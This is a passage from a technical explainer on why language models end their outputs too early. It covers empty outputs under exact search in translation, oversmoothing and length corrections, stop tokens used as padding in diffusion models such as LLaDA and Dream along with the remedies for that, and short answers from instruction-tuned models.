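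Murray and Chiang trace the problem to label bias. The probabilities of everything that can follow a given start must sum to 1, so if a model gives a bad start too much probability, later steps can't reduce the total probability of the outputs that begin with it. They illustrate this with a toy system that translates "un hélicoptère" word by word. After "a", it can write "helicopter", "chopper" or "whirlybird", but after "an" it can write only "autogyro". If "a" has a probability of 0.7 and "an" 0.3, the three phrases with "a" get about 0.23 each, and "an autogyro" is the most probable output at 0.3. The stop token is the extreme case because nothing can follow it, so its probability is never divided among continuations. To keep the empty output from scoring highest, a model must make the probability of stopping at the first step lower than the probability of an entire translation that it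 has not yet written.

### Exact search

Even a beam of 1,000 examines only a tiny fraction of the possible outputs. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, developed a search algorithm that always finds the most probable output. Since every added token lowers the probability, the algorithm can abandon a partial output as soon as it becomes less probable than a finished one it has already found. In the worked example, once the algorithm has found the empty output, it can drop the good translation at the 19th token.

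They applied this search to a Transformer and 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German:

| Decoding | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Most probable output missed | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

The usual decoding methods worked well only because they often missed the most probable output, which was almost always empty for source sentences of more than 40 tokens. In other designs, the share of most probable outputs that were empty ranged from 25.8% for a larger Transformer to 47.7% for an LSTM.

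Excluding the empty output did not remove the bias toward short translations. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many of the most probable outputs were only slightly longer than this minimum.

### Why the empty output is so probable

Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, removed every empty sentence from their training data, so the stop token never came first in training. With a beam width of 512, their German–English system still gave empty outputs for 52.5% of 200 test sentences.

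One identified cause is label smoothing. As in the copying experiments, training reserved 10% of the probability for tokens other than the correct one. Without smoothing, the German–English system gave human translations an average log-probability of −0.40 per token, so a 20-token translation at that average would score −8.0, higher than the empty output's −8.94. With smoothing, the average fell to −0.51, so the same translation would score −10.2, lower than the empty output's −9.41. Smoothing therefore lowered the empty output's score by 0.47 and the translation's by 2.2.

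Label smoothing is only part of the explanation, because 43% of outputs were still empty without it. In *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021), Peters and Martins found that label smoothing usually increased how often the empty output scored higher than the one from beam search. Systems that could give some tokens a probability of exactly zero had the problem much less often.

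Shi and colleagues also blame the use of one stop token for outputs of every length. A network scores the stop token by comparing its current hidden state with a fixed list of numbers that represents the token. The same list has to work whether an output ends at step 5 or step 50, so the network assigns some probability to lengths that never occurred in training. This effect should be larger when source sentences of a given length have translations of many different lengths. To test this, they kept only the English–German training pairs with the most common target lengths for each source length. Empty outputs fell from 42.5% to 20% when they kept the most frequent 75% of lengths, and to 1% when they kept 50%.

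They then replaced the single stop token with 512 stop tokens, each valid at only one output length. In the German–English system, this reduced empty outputs from 52.5% to 2.5%, but the translations were still only 74% as long as the human ones.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that even a perfectly trained model could give its highest score to a bad output. Suppose one training example in 10,000 has an empty translation by mistake, and a sentence has 20,000 equally good translations. A perfect model would give each good translation a probability of about 0.00005 and the empty one 0.0001. Empty training examples can't explain the results of Shi and colleagues, who had removed them, but the number of good alternatives matters in both accounts.

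The same pattern appeared in larger language models. Yoshida and colleagues ran exact searches on 1,000 prompts with LLaMA-7B, a general language model from 2023, and two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, Alpaca and Guanaco. The most probable output was empty for 70.7% of prompts with LLaMA-7B, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. In the fine-tuned models, the prompts with empty outputs were generally open-ended questions, which have many good answers.

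### Oversmoothing

Kulikov, Eremeev and Cho (2021), in *Characterizing and addressing the issue of oversmoothing in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, measured the bias at every point in a translation. For a human translation y of T tokens, counting the stop token, they asked at each step t before the last whether

p(EOS | y_<t) > p(y_t | y_<t) × … × p(y_T | y_<T).

When this holds, stopping at step t gives a more probable output than finishing the sentence. The oversmoothing rate is the share of steps where this happens. In the worked example, if the stop probability stayed at 0.0001 until the end, stopping would give the more probable output at the first two of 19 steps, a rate of about 11%.

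The rates in translation systems ranged from 34% to 56%. The ideal rate is above zero, because the start of a sentence can be a complete sentence and some early endings are therefore legitimate. But Kulikov and colleagues considered all the rates they measured far too high.

To reduce them, they added a penalty to the training loss. At each step, the penalty is

max(0, log p(EOS | y_<t) − [log p(y_t | y_<t) + … + log p(y_T | y_<T)] + m),

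where m is a small safety margin. In the worked example, the first step has a penalty of −9.21 − (−10.22) = 1.01, plus the margin. Training can reduce this by making the stop token less probable or the rest of the translation more probable. The penalty disappears once finishing beats stopping by at least m. The total loss is

(1 − α) × usual loss + α × average penalty,

and α controls how much the penalty counts.

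Fine-tuning with a strong penalty reduced the rate from 34% to 3% in a German–English system and from 56% to 17% in a Chinese–English one. The systems predicted human translations about as well as before, so models with similar values of the usual training loss can evidently have very different stop probabilities. When α was at least 0.8, wider beams no longer shortened the translations much. Quality still fell as the beam widened, but by less, and the penalty did not visibly improve quality with narrow beams.

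Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva used a simpler version of this idea in image captioning. They fine-tuned models only to make the stop token less probable at the end of their own captions. With one of their three models, average length on a test set rose from about 10 words to 34, while coherence stayed about the same, at 3.27 out of 5 compared with 3.13. Blocking the stop token in the original model gave captions of 30 words but reduced coherence to 1.33. Forced continuation can therefore underestimate what a model could write after a small change to its stop probability. However, fine-tuning somewhat reduced coherence in the other two models.

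### Length normalisation and word rewards

Most translation systems leave the stop probability alone and adjust how the search compares finished outputs. Length normalisation divides an output's log-probability s by its number of tokens m:

s′ = s / m.

In the worked example, the good translation scores −10.22/20 = −0.51, well above the empty output's −9.21/1 = −9.21. Google's 2016 translation system used a variant that divides by ((5 + m)/6)^α, where α controls the strength of the correction.

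A word reward instead adds a fixed bonus γ for each token:

s′ = s + γm.

Here the good translation scores highest if γ is above about 0.05. Murray and Chiang tuned the reward on about 1,000 sentences, raising γ when the system's translations were shorter than the human ones and lowering it when they were longer.

With a beam width of 1,000, the reward raised the Russian–English system from 3.7 BLEU to 25.7, and normalisation raised it to 25.3. Both scores were still slightly below those at a width of 10. The right reward also varied widely between systems with the same data, design and beam width of 10, from 0.35 for English–French to 1.20 for French–English. The English–French system's outputs were already slightly too long, and both corrections lowered its BLEU a little at that width.

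These methods correct the length without checking whether the translation is complete or accurate. Stahlberg and Byrne repeated their exact search with length normalisation on the 48.3% of sentences for which it finished in reasonable time. The average length rose from 74% to 103% of that of the human translations, and BLEU rose from 27.2 to 36.4. An ordinary beam search of width 10 without normalisation scored slightly higher on the same sentences, at 37.0.

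Normalisation also can't remove a bad output of normal length. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a system that has a one-in-a-billion probability of copying the source sentence instead of translating it. If a good translation has a probability of 0.6 per token, the copy is more probable when both are at least 41 tokens long. Dividing the two scores by the same length doesn't change which is higher.

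### What this means for ability

In these systems, greedy decoding or a narrow beam usually finds a good translation of the right length without blocking the stop token. The algorithm rejects that translation for a shorter one only when it compares whole outputs. Early stopping therefore depends on both the model and the search method. The copying networks, by contrast, ended early even under greedy decoding, because they gave the stop token the highest probability at a particular step.

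This suggests testing a translation that is too short by decoding the source sentence again with a narrower beam. If the missing part appears and is correct, the model was able to produce it, but the wider search had selected a shorter output instead.

Exact search at a fixed length gives more direct evidence. When Stahlberg and Byrne required each output to be as long as the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 BLEU, slightly above the 37.0 from beam search. However, the human translation supplied the length, and the test again covered only the sentences for which the search finished.

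Yoshida and colleagues fixed the output length at various values up to 12 tokens in a Chinese–English system whose most probable output was empty for 57.7% of sentences. The shortest outputs were often fragments, but the longer ones were nearly always fluent and relevant to the source. The researchers had thought that removing empty outputs might expose other faults, such as endless repetition, but it did not. Fluent outputs can still be inaccurate, and 12 tokens is short for a translation, so the results provide little evidence about the long sentences that are most prone to empty outputs.

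### Language-model translators and long documents

The clearest evidence for this mechanism dates from 2018 to 2023, and newer translation systems may be less affected. *Salute the Classic* (2024), which fine-tuned Llama 2 models to translate German into English, concludes that the beam-search problem may not apply to large language models. But beam search can miss an empty output that exact search would find, and no one appears to have published exact-search results for models from 2025 or 2026.

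Current practice also tends to avoid the wide beams that cause the problem. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) tested two large translation models with beam widths of only 1 to 7, because earlier work had found very wide ones ineffective.

A more thorough search can expose other faults in a language model. In *An Empirical Study of Translation Hypothesis Ensembling with Large Language Models* (2023), LLaMA answered in the wrong language for 11.2% of English–German translations with greedy decoding and 25.2% with beam search. After instruction tuning, the rate with beam search was 4%.

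Short outputs still occur in small models. *Benchmarking Arabic–Russian Machine Translation* (2026) found that 48% of translations by the multilingual model mT5-small were too short, compared with 0.4% for its larger version, mT5-large. Some of the short outputs contained only a special filler symbol. The comparison doesn't show that the search method caused the short outputs.

Large language models now omit text mainly when they translate long documents. In *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) had seven openly available models translate a Chinese book into English in segments of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They matched each sentence of the translation with the source to find omissions and invented text. Most models got much worse at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, and omissions and invented text both contributed heavily to the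 decline. At 4,000 tokens, EuroLLM summarised the text instead of translating it. Qwen2.5-72B remained fairly stable and improved slightly up to 4,000 tokens.

An omission in such a translation doesn't always mean the model stopped early, because a model can skip a paragraph and then continue to the last sentence. The longest segments were also close to the models' output limits, so those limits may have cut off some translations.

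Dividing a document into shorter pieces can help. *Doc2FRC* (Wang, Lin et al., 2026) compared translating whole transcripts of talks with translating them in pieces of mostly 256 to 512 tokens. Using pieces raised Qwen2.5-7B's BLEU score from 25.9 to 30.0 when it translated from English into six other languages, but made almost no difference in the opposite direction. The paper attributes the trouble with whole documents partly to a mismatch between the lengths in training and in use, which is a separate cause from the search for the most probable output.

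## Stop tokens used as padding in diffusion language models

A left-to-right model emits the stop token only after writing everything before it. A diffusion language model fills a fixed row of masked positions in any order, so it may place a stop token at position 5 while positions 1 to 4 are still empty, which leaves only four tokens for the answer.

### Filling a row of masked positions

A diffusion language model learns by restoring hidden tokens. For each training example, the software draws a masking rate λ between 0 and 1 and hides each token of the answer with probability λ. The loss for that example is

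−(1/λ) × [sum of log p(x_i | visible tokens) over the hidden positions i].

A low rate hides few tokens, and dividing by λ makes up for this. The visible tokens can be on either side of a hidden one, whereas a left-to-right model predicts each token only from those to its left.

To get an answer, a developer chooses the length of the row, and every position starts masked. In a single pass, the network assigns probabilities to the possible tokens at all the masked positions. The decoding algorithm chooses one or more positions, writes the most probable token at each, and runs the network again with those tokens visible. The standard version never changes a token it has written.

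The most widely used rule, confidence decoding, fills the position where the network's top token has the highest probability. Suppose that on an empty row the top token has a probability of 0.40 at position 1 ("The"), 0.10 at position 30, and 0.98 at the last position (the stop token). The algorithm writes the stop token first. Developers use this rule so that easy tokens, settled early, can guide the choice of harder ones, but the last position is easy only because most training answers ended long before it.

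### Why padding enters the training loss

A left-to-right model's loss normally excludes padding, but a diffusion model has to fill every position in its sequence, including those after the answer, so it has to learn what belongs there. LLaDA and Dream, two openly available diffusion models with 8 and 7 billion parameters, learned to fill these positions with stop tokens.

*Rainbow Padding* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) traces early stopping to the use of the same stop token both to end an answer and to pad the positions after it. A 100-token answer in a row of 1,024 positions has one stop token that marks its end and 923 that are padding. Averaged over the training data, the network's stop probability at each position comes to match the share of training rows with a stop token there, which approaches 1 near the end of the row.

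### More room, shorter answers

LLaDA's answers get shorter as the row gets longer, even though extra positions should do no harm because the model can fill them with padding. When Kim and colleagues asked for a recursive factorial function, LLaDA wrote a correct one in a row of 128 positions. With 1,024 positions, it wrote "Sure," and filled the rest with stop tokens.

Another question asked for the difference between 120% of 30 and 130% of 20. With 128 positions, LLaDA worked out 36 − 26 = 10. With 1,024, it answered "4" and stopped. The early ending had left room for only a bare number, without the working. Because "4" is not a correct prefix of the longer solution, a prefix check would count it as wrong content.

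Kim and colleagues measured LLaDA's stop probability on an empty row of 1,024 positions. It rises steeply towards the end and is close to 1 at the last positions. Once the algorithm has written a stop token there, the stop probability also rises at earlier positions, even ten tokens to the left. The model is then most confident at these positions, so the algorithm writes stop tokens there too. They call this spread "EOS overflow". In longer rows, stop tokens make up a larger share of the first half of the tokens that the algorithm writes.

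### Rotating the padding tokens

As a remedy, Kim and colleagues propose Rainbow Padding, which marks the end of the answer with a single stop token and fills the remaining positions with a repeating cycle of different padding tokens. With seven padding tokens, the cycle runs from the first to the seventh and then starts again.

The cycle lowers the network's confidence in any one padding token. Because the cycle starts right after the stop token, the padding token at position 900 depends on where the answer ends, and the network can't predict one without the other. If all seven padding tokens are equally likely, each has a probability of at most 1/7, or about 14%. Kim and colleagues found that no padding token had a probability above 0.2 at the first step. The network can therefore have higher confidence in words in the answer than in the padding, and the algorithm writes those words first.

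To test the method, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of LLaDA and Dream, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. They used the same 500,000 examples each time and changed only the padding. The table shows results with 1,024 positions on competition mathematics (MATH), school word problems (GSM8K) and short programming tasks (HumanEval). Length is the average number of tokens before the first stop token.

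| Model | Test | Stop tokens as padding: accuracy | Length | Seven padding tokens: accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | MATH | 0.9% | 1.4 | 34.3% | 285.7 |
| LLaDA | GSM8K | 40.2% | 10.6 | 79.6% | 115.7 |
| LLaDA | HumanEval | 20.7% | 13.7 | 40.2% | 129.3 |
| Dream | MATH | 0.0% | 0.1 | 34.3% | 942.0 |
| Dream | GSM8K | 9.1% | 3.1 | 77.3% | 142.8 |
| Dream | HumanEval | 22.6% | 10.6 | 48.8% | 130.2 |

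Both models saw the same answers in training, so the padding scheme accounts for the difference. With stop tokens as padding, LLaDA got 40.2% of the word problems right even though its answers averaged only 10.6 tokens. Evidently, some of these problems need little or no working.

Dream's average of 942 tokens on MATH is suspicious because it nearly fills the available positions, as did its average of 470 when it had 512 positions. Either Dream often failed to stop, or it sometimes skipped the stop token and went straight to padding, which this measure would count as part of the answer. One of the published LLaDA outputs skips the stop token in this way.

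### How many padding tokens are enough

Giving the padding its own token would separate the two roles of the stop token, but Kim and colleagues found that one padding token was not enough. They compared four cycle lengths in LLaDA:

| Number of padding tokens | MATH | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9% | 15.9% | 39.0% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 58.3% | 37.8% |
| 7 | 34.3% | 79.6% | 40.2% |
| 20 | 36.2% | 76.5% | 36.0% |

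On GSM8K, padding with a single new token scored even lower than padding with stop tokens, which scored 40.2%. The late positions are just as predictable when they all hold the same new token, so the algorithm still fills them first. With seven different padding tokens the problem largely disappears, and using 20 gives no clear further gain. Differences of a few points mean little, because Kim and colleagues tested MATH and GSM8K on random samples of just over 100 problems.

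The order of the cycle matters too. When Kim and colleagues chose each padding token at random, the models failed to learn where padding belonged. Random tokens are unpredictable even when the end of the answer is known, so the network keeps using capacity on them. The fixed cycle is easy to learn, and the loss on padding fell almost to zero within the first 5% of a pass through the training data.

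### Evidence from the same weights

Changing the decoding algorithm can also prevent early stopping. LLaDA's developers offer block decoding, which divides the sequence into equal blocks and finishes each one before starting the next. The algorithm can't write a stop token at position 1,000 while still filling the first block.

Kim and colleagues took the version of LLaDA that had learned to use stop tokens as padding and divided its 1,024 positions into 16 blocks of 64. Accuracy rose from 0.9% to 25.7% on MATH, from 40.2% to 76.5% on GSM8K, and from 20.7% to 41.5% on HumanEval. The weights were unchanged, so the model already had much of the ability it had failed to show. By the behavioural definition, it was unwilling on these problems. On MATH it still scored nearly nine points below the version with seven padding tokens.

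Kim and colleagues object that using blocks prevents the model from writing in any order, and that the results depend heavily on block size. With four blocks of 256 tokens, the same model scored only 4.8% on MATH, because the end of a block that long is still predictable.

### Briefly retraining finished models

Rainbow Padding also works on models already trained to follow instructions. Kim and colleagues added a small set of weights to the released versions of LLaDA and Dream and trained those weights for one pass through their 500,000 examples. The original instruction training had used three passes through 4.5 million examples for LLaDA and 1.8 million for Dream.

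| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | MATH | 0.1% | 21.9% |
| LLaDA | GSM8K | 3.0% | 72.7% |
| LLaDA | HumanEval | 11.0% | 38.4% |
| Dream | MATH | 0.0% | 32.4% |
| Dream | GSM8K | 60.6% | 77.3% |
| Dream | HumanEval | 24.4% | 47.6% |

This result alone is weak evidence of an existing ability, because half a million examples can teach a model something new. The block-decoding result is stronger evidence because it involved no further training. LLaDA's score of 21.9% on MATH is well below the 34.3% of the version that was trained to follow instructions with Rainbow Padding from the start. One short round of retraining may not fully undo the earlier training, although the two versions also differed in the number of passes and in their earlier data.

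### How stop tokens spread to the left

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *VoidPadding*, describe the spread of stop tokens mathematically. Let ℓ be the length of a training answer without its stop token, and let F be the distribution of these lengths:

F(m) = Pr(ℓ ≤ m).

When stop tokens serve as padding, position i holds a stop token whenever the answer has at most i − 1 tokens. The share of training answers this short is F(i − 1). Liu and colleagues assume that the model's stop probability at position i of an empty row is also F(i − 1), and they define r as the first position where this probability exceeds one half. The row has L positions, and the algorithm fills it in blocks of B positions, with B = L if it may write anywhere in the row.

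They prove two theorems:

1. If r ≤ B, then every position from r to B that the algorithm selects on the empty row receives a stop token.
2. Once all positions from r to L hold stop tokens, any earlier position i with 2F(i − 1) > F(r − 1) also receives one if the algorithm selects it.

The first theorem follows directly from the definition of r. If the stop token has a probability above one half, no other token can be more probable.

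The second depends on how the visible stop tokens change the probabilities. In training, a row had stop tokens at every position from r onwards only if its answer had at most r − 1 tokens. Among these shorter answers, the share with a stop token at position i is

F(i − 1) / F(r − 1).

Liu and colleagues assume that the model has also learned this conditional probability. When that probability exceeds one half, which is the theorem's condition, the stop token is again the most probable choice.

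For example, suppose training answers are spread evenly from 1 to 400 tokens, so that F(m) = m/400 up to 400. On an empty row, the stop probability first exceeds one half at position 202, where it is 201/400. Once stop tokens fill the row from there, the second theorem applies to any position where

2(i − 1)/400 > 201/400,

which means position 102 and beyond. Stop tokens first take the positions beyond about 200 and then spread left to about 100, although half of the training answers had more than 200 tokens.

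The spread need not end there. If stop tokens fill every position from s onwards, the same assumptions give the position just before them a stop probability of

F(s − 2) / F(s − 1) = (s − 2)/(s − 1).

This confidence is 99.5% when s is 202, 98% when s is 52, and still 91% when s is 12. Few words in an unwritten answer would have such high confidence, so confidence decoding could keep adding stop tokens until they reached almost to the start of the row. This fits the very short answers that Kim and colleagues observed.

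The theorems don't account for the prompt. The stop probability at position 200 should be lower when the prompt asks for a proof than when it asks for a single number, and a model that could predict each answer's length exactly should not stop early. To check their first assumption, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA's base version with stop tokens as padding and measured its stop probability at up to 1,024 positions. The stop probability closely matched both F and the share of stop tokens in the training data. But it was averaged over many prompts, so it could still have varied with the length each prompt called for.

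### Banning the stop token

Liu and colleagues also tested the model's ability directly by blocking the stop token throughout decoding. Because the stop token was also the padding token, this kept the model from ending its content with either a stop or padding. They gave the released version of LLaDA 512 positions and let the algorithm write in any of them. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 28.43% to 70.66%.

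The same model scored 76.80% with blocks of 64 positions and the stop token allowed. Banning the stop token therefore recovered about 87% of the accuracy that LLaDA lost when it could write anywhere. On most of these problems, LLaDA could write a correct solution but ended the answer too soon.

Forced to fill all 512 positions, LLaDA often repeated its reasoning and its answer. Liu and colleagues scored the first answer they could extract and ignored the rest. This scoring helps the model less than the length oracle in SCAN did, because it gives the model no information about the correct number. But the scores don't show that the model could no longer end its output.

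Kim and colleagues give an example of such an output. They lowered the confidence of the stop token so that the algorithm wrote it last, and asked LLaDA which of several vectors point along a line with slope 2/5. LLaDA chose three, one of which has a slope of 5/2. It then wrote a new problem about the function 1/x, solved it, and repeated both the problem and the solution. The prompt contained three worked examples, so adding more problems continued the pattern.

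### Hiding the stop tokens already written

The two theorems describe separate stages, and Liu and colleagues tried to find out which stage does more damage. They let the algorithm write stop tokens at the end of the row as usual, but blocked attention to each one's position once it was written, so the network could not use it when predicting the other tokens.

In the case Liu and colleagues present, the first stop tokens still appeared at the end of the row but didn't spread. LLaDA filled the earlier positions with a correct solution, whereas with normal attention it had stopped early on the same prompt. They conclude that the leftward spread is the main cause of early stopping, and that a few stop tokens at the far end are fairly harmless.

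This is a causal test, but they illustrate it with a single prompt, which can't show how often the spread is to blame.

### A padding token that never appears

Liu and colleagues propose VoidPadding, which uses one new padding token, VOID. They ban VOID during decoding to avoid the problem that Kim and colleagues found with a single padding token. The model can still end its answer, which it couldn't do if the stop token were banned. Liu and colleagues also change decoding to stop once every position before the first stop token is full, discarding the rest of the row.

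The table shows what each part contributes. All the scores are for LLaDA on GSM8K with 512 positions and no division into blocks.

| Training and decoding | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Released model | 28.43% |
| Released model, stop token banned | 70.66% |
| Retrained with seven rotating padding tokens | 66.57% |
| Retrained with VOID, VOID allowed in the output | 14.40% |
| Retrained with VOID, VOID banned, whole row filled | 65.66% |
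| Retrained with VOID, VOID banned, decoding ends at the stop token | 78.62% |

The score of 14.40% is close to the 15.9% that Kim and colleagues measured with a single padding token. In both experiments, separating the stop token from the padding did not help by itself, because the algorithm still wrote padding too early. Banning VOID raises accuracy sharply, but the algorithm then has to fill the space after the answer with other tokens. The setup in the last row of the table avoids this by ending at the stop token, and LLaDA then does slightly better than the released model did with small blocks.

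Results on other tests were less consistent. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the retrained LLaDA scored 41.6% with blocks of 128 positions but only 27.6% without blocks. The released model scored 37.6% with blocks and 16.6% without, so VOID removed only part of the loss. On HumanEval, the released model scored slightly higher without blocks (44.51%) than with blocks of 64 (42.68%), and retraining lowered its score slightly. Kim and colleagues found a large loss on HumanEval, but they used rows twice as long.

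The probability a model assigns to padding can also help set the length of the row. If VOID is improbable at the end of an empty row, the row is probably too short for the answer. Before decoding, Liu and colleagues start with 64 positions and add blocks until VOID is probable enough at the end and other tokens are improbable enough. On four mathematics and programming tests, this raised LLaDA's average score from 38.61% with a fixed row of 64 positions to 51.34%. The retrained model can therefore estimate how much space an answer needs, as long as the algorithm doesn't add padding to the answer based on that estimate.

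### Stop only at the leftmost gap

Makarov, Xu and Kang (2026), in *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback*, tested a milder restriction that needs no retraining. They let the algorithm write a stop token only at the first position that is still masked, so everything before the token is already complete. The model still ends its own answers, without being given any content or the correct length, so this is a fairer test of ability than a complete ban combined with a length oracle.

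The decoding algorithm can write several tokens per pass, filling every position where the top token has a probability of at least 0.9. If no position qualifies, it fills only the position whose top token has the highest probability. On a mostly empty row, that token is often a stop token far to the right, with a probability of only about 0.64 to 0.70.

They compared this algorithm with two restricted versions on GSM8K. One restricts only the stop token, and the other fills only an unbroken run of positions starting at the leftmost gap. Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion (NLD) is a family of models trained on blocks of 32 positions. Fast-dLLM v2 is a left-to-right model that its developers converted to diffusion. The table also gives the number of positions open to the algorithm at one time.

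| Model | Open positions | Any token anywhere | Stop token only at the leftmost gap | All tokens from the leftmost gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLD-3B | 256 | 54.5% | 87.2% | 88.1% |
| NLD-8B | 256 | 73.8% | 90.4% | 88.8% |
| LLaDA, prompt A | 256 | 50.6% | 54.0% | 71.6% |
| LLaDA, prompt B | 256 | 35.5% | 57.4% | 82.3% |
| Fast-dLLM v2 | 128 | 79.4% | 79.5% | 85.4% |

In the two NLD models, early stop tokens explain almost the whole loss. LLaDA also loses points because of its other tokens. With prompt B, restricting the stop token gains 21.9 points, and restricting the other tokens gains another 24.9. With prompt A, almost all of the gain comes from the other tokens. Fast-dLLM v2 gains almost nothing from the stop-token rule but six points from writing all tokens in order, so it must have been writing words or numbers before the text that should determine them.

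The cause also depends on the task. On HumanEval with 128 open positions, NLD-3B's score rose from 64.6% to 70.1% with the stop-token rule, and to 81.1% when the model wrote all tokens in order. More than half of the 16.5-point gap therefore came from words written too soon, though the same model rarely had this problem on GSM8K.

The number of tokens the algorithm writes per pass makes little difference, and the order in which it fills the positions matters much more. With 256 open positions, NLD-3B scored 55.0% when the algorithm wrote only the most confident token at each step and 54.5% when it could write several.

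### How early is too early

Makarov and colleagues also found that, with 256 open positions, about 80% of NLD-3B's answers on GSM8K received a stop token while an earlier position was still empty. The fallback wrote about half of these stop tokens. In those cases, 26% of the answers were correct, but NLD-3B solved 89% of the same problems when it could place a stop token only in the leftmost empty position.

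The worst cases had a stop token within four positions of the leftmost gap, leaving room for at most a few more tokens. Of 139 such answers, 1% were correct, and the stop-token rule raised this to 84%. Early stop tokens that had passed the 0.9 threshold did much less harm, lowering accuracy by 3 to 14 points in the settings that Makarov and colleagues studied.

A stop token written early can still be in the right place. With 64 or fewer open positions, NLD-3B still wrote many stop tokens before it wrote the text, but its answers were about as long and as accurate as with the rule. A small block limits how far ahead the algorithm can place a stop token, so the token is often close to where the answer would have ended anyway.

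The required output length also matters. With 128 open positions, 83% of NLD-3B's news summaries were less than half as long as those it wrote in small blocks, but none were that short when it wrote all tokens from the leftmost gap. LLaDA's translations changed very little, because the reference translations had a median of only 17 words and few of its outputs had been cut short.

These large losses occur mainly when the algorithm can write far ahead. NLD-3B scored 87.6% without any special rule when it wrote in blocks of 32 positions, the size used in its training. Makarov and colleagues found that larger blocks did little to increase the number of tokens written per pass. Most tokens reached the threshold only when the leftmost gap was a few positions away, so writing only from that gap was about as fast.

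### The replay test

An early token can make an answer wrong long before the error becomes visible. To find where failures begin, Makarov and colleagues decoded each problem twice with the same model, once with the usual algorithm and once from left to right, one token at a time. They then selected the problems that only the left-to-right run solved and found the first token at which the usual run differed from it.

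The replay was identical to the usual run up to that step. At that step, they let the algorithm write only from the leftmost gap, and then they returned to the usual rule. If the answer became correct, the change at that step had repaired it.

Changing any step might repair some answers by chance. As a control, Makarov and colleagues replayed the same failed answers but changed an earlier step, chosen to be as similar as possible to the first departure. The table shows how often each change repaired the answer.

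| Model and test | Open positions | Failed answers | Changed at first departure | Changed at an earlier step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLD-3B, GSM8K | 128 | 77 | 44.2% | 29.2% |
| NLD-3B, GSM8K | 256 | 325 | 29.5% | 22.3% |
| NLD-3B, MATH-500 | 128 | 33 | 24.2% | 6.3% |
| Fast-dLLM v2, GSM8K | 128 | 114 | 47.4% | 8.2% |
| Fast-dLLM v2, MATH-500 | 128 | 73 | 28.8% | 10.6% |

For Fast-dLLM v2 on GSM8K, the first departure was clearly an important step. The evidence is weaker for NLD-3B on the same test, because a change at an earlier step often worked too. These failures probably don't depend on one bad token. If the algorithm is about to write stop tokens across the end of the row, a change at any of several steps may allow enough text to be written first.

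Makarov and colleagues chose the departure step knowing that the answer had failed, which could exaggerate the step's importance. They therefore also replayed randomly chosen steps and adjusted for differences such as position and distance from the leftmost gap. The first departure still had an effect of about 7 points for NLD-3B and 31 for Fast-dLLM v2. They did not run replays on LLaDA.

The test covers all kinds of tokens, so it measures more than early stopping. In NLD-3B, about 20% of the failures began in the padding after an answer that had ended early. Across the four models, the fallback wrote 11–35% of the tokens but started 61–72% of the failures. It runs only when the network has low confidence at every position, and it may then fill a position far from the existing text.

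Some newer models can correct such choices. DiffusionGemma-26B can replace tokens that its decoding algorithm has already accepted. When Makarov and colleagues prevented this, its average accuracy on four tasks fell from 94.3% to 91.5%. Preventing changes only to tokens written ahead of the leftmost gap caused most of that drop. They did not measure stop tokens separately, but a model that can remove an early stop token does not have to fit its answer into the space before that token.

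### Blocking compared with distillation

Another approach is to prepare the model for the unusual patterns of gaps that fast decoding creates. In Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CD4LM*, a copy of LLaDA, called the student, learns from the original model, called the teacher. Both receive the same training answer, but the student sees fewer of its tokens. The student's loss is

w × (difference from the teacher's probabilities) + (1 − w) × (loss on the correct tokens),

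where the weight w shifts the emphasis from the teacher to the correct tokens as training goes on. This method, a form of distillation, gives the student practice with many random patterns of gaps, so that its predictions depend less on the order in which an algorithm fills them.

Liang and colleagues also block the stop token during decoding to prevent very short outputs, so a good score for the whole system doesn't show that distillation prevents early stopping. Their main GSM8K result, 77.6% at 5.18 times the speed of ordinary LLaDA decoding, uses blocks of 32 positions. LLaDA scores 77.4% at that block size without distillation, so there was little early stopping to correct.

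The difference appears when LLaDA can write anywhere in a row of 256 positions. Makarov and colleagues reran LLaDA in the evaluation software that Liang and colleagues had released, using its set of 440 GSM8K problems. They changed one setting at a time and did no retraining:

| Decoding of LLaDA without distillation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Blocks of 32 positions | 77.7% |
| One block of 256 positions | 13.2% |
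| One block, different chat template | 27.5% |
| One block, stop token only at the leftmost gap | 64.5% |
| One block, every token at the leftmost gap | 79.3% |

The stop-token rule alone recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy. Writing every token at the leftmost gap recovered the rest, with the same number of passes through the network. The original LLaDA could therefore solve these problems in a single long block without distillation.

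Distillation may make decoding faster or more reliable, but it won't necessarily keep the model from stopping early. The student partly learns to match the teacher's probabilities, and the teacher learned to use stop tokens as padding.

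## Why instruction-tuned models end long answers early

Chat assistants that write from left to right avoid LLaDA's padding problem, but they still have to learn where an answer ends. A newly pretrained model continues whatever text it receives. To make it respond to requests, developers fine-tune it on example requests paired with finished answers, a step called instruction tuning. Each answer ends with a stop token.

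A model that can read a whole book may still write only a few pages. The user supplies the input, so the model doesn't have to predict where the input ends. Long documents in pretraining teach the model to use distant text, but it learns how long a reply should be from the example answers in instruction tuning.

### Answers as long as the training examples

In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words, such as an article on the history of the Roman Empire. None wrote much more than 2,000 words. The researchers had set the token limits as high as possible and no answer broke off at the limit, so token limits were not the cause. When they asked for more than 10,000 words, the average answer got shorter because the models refused more often.

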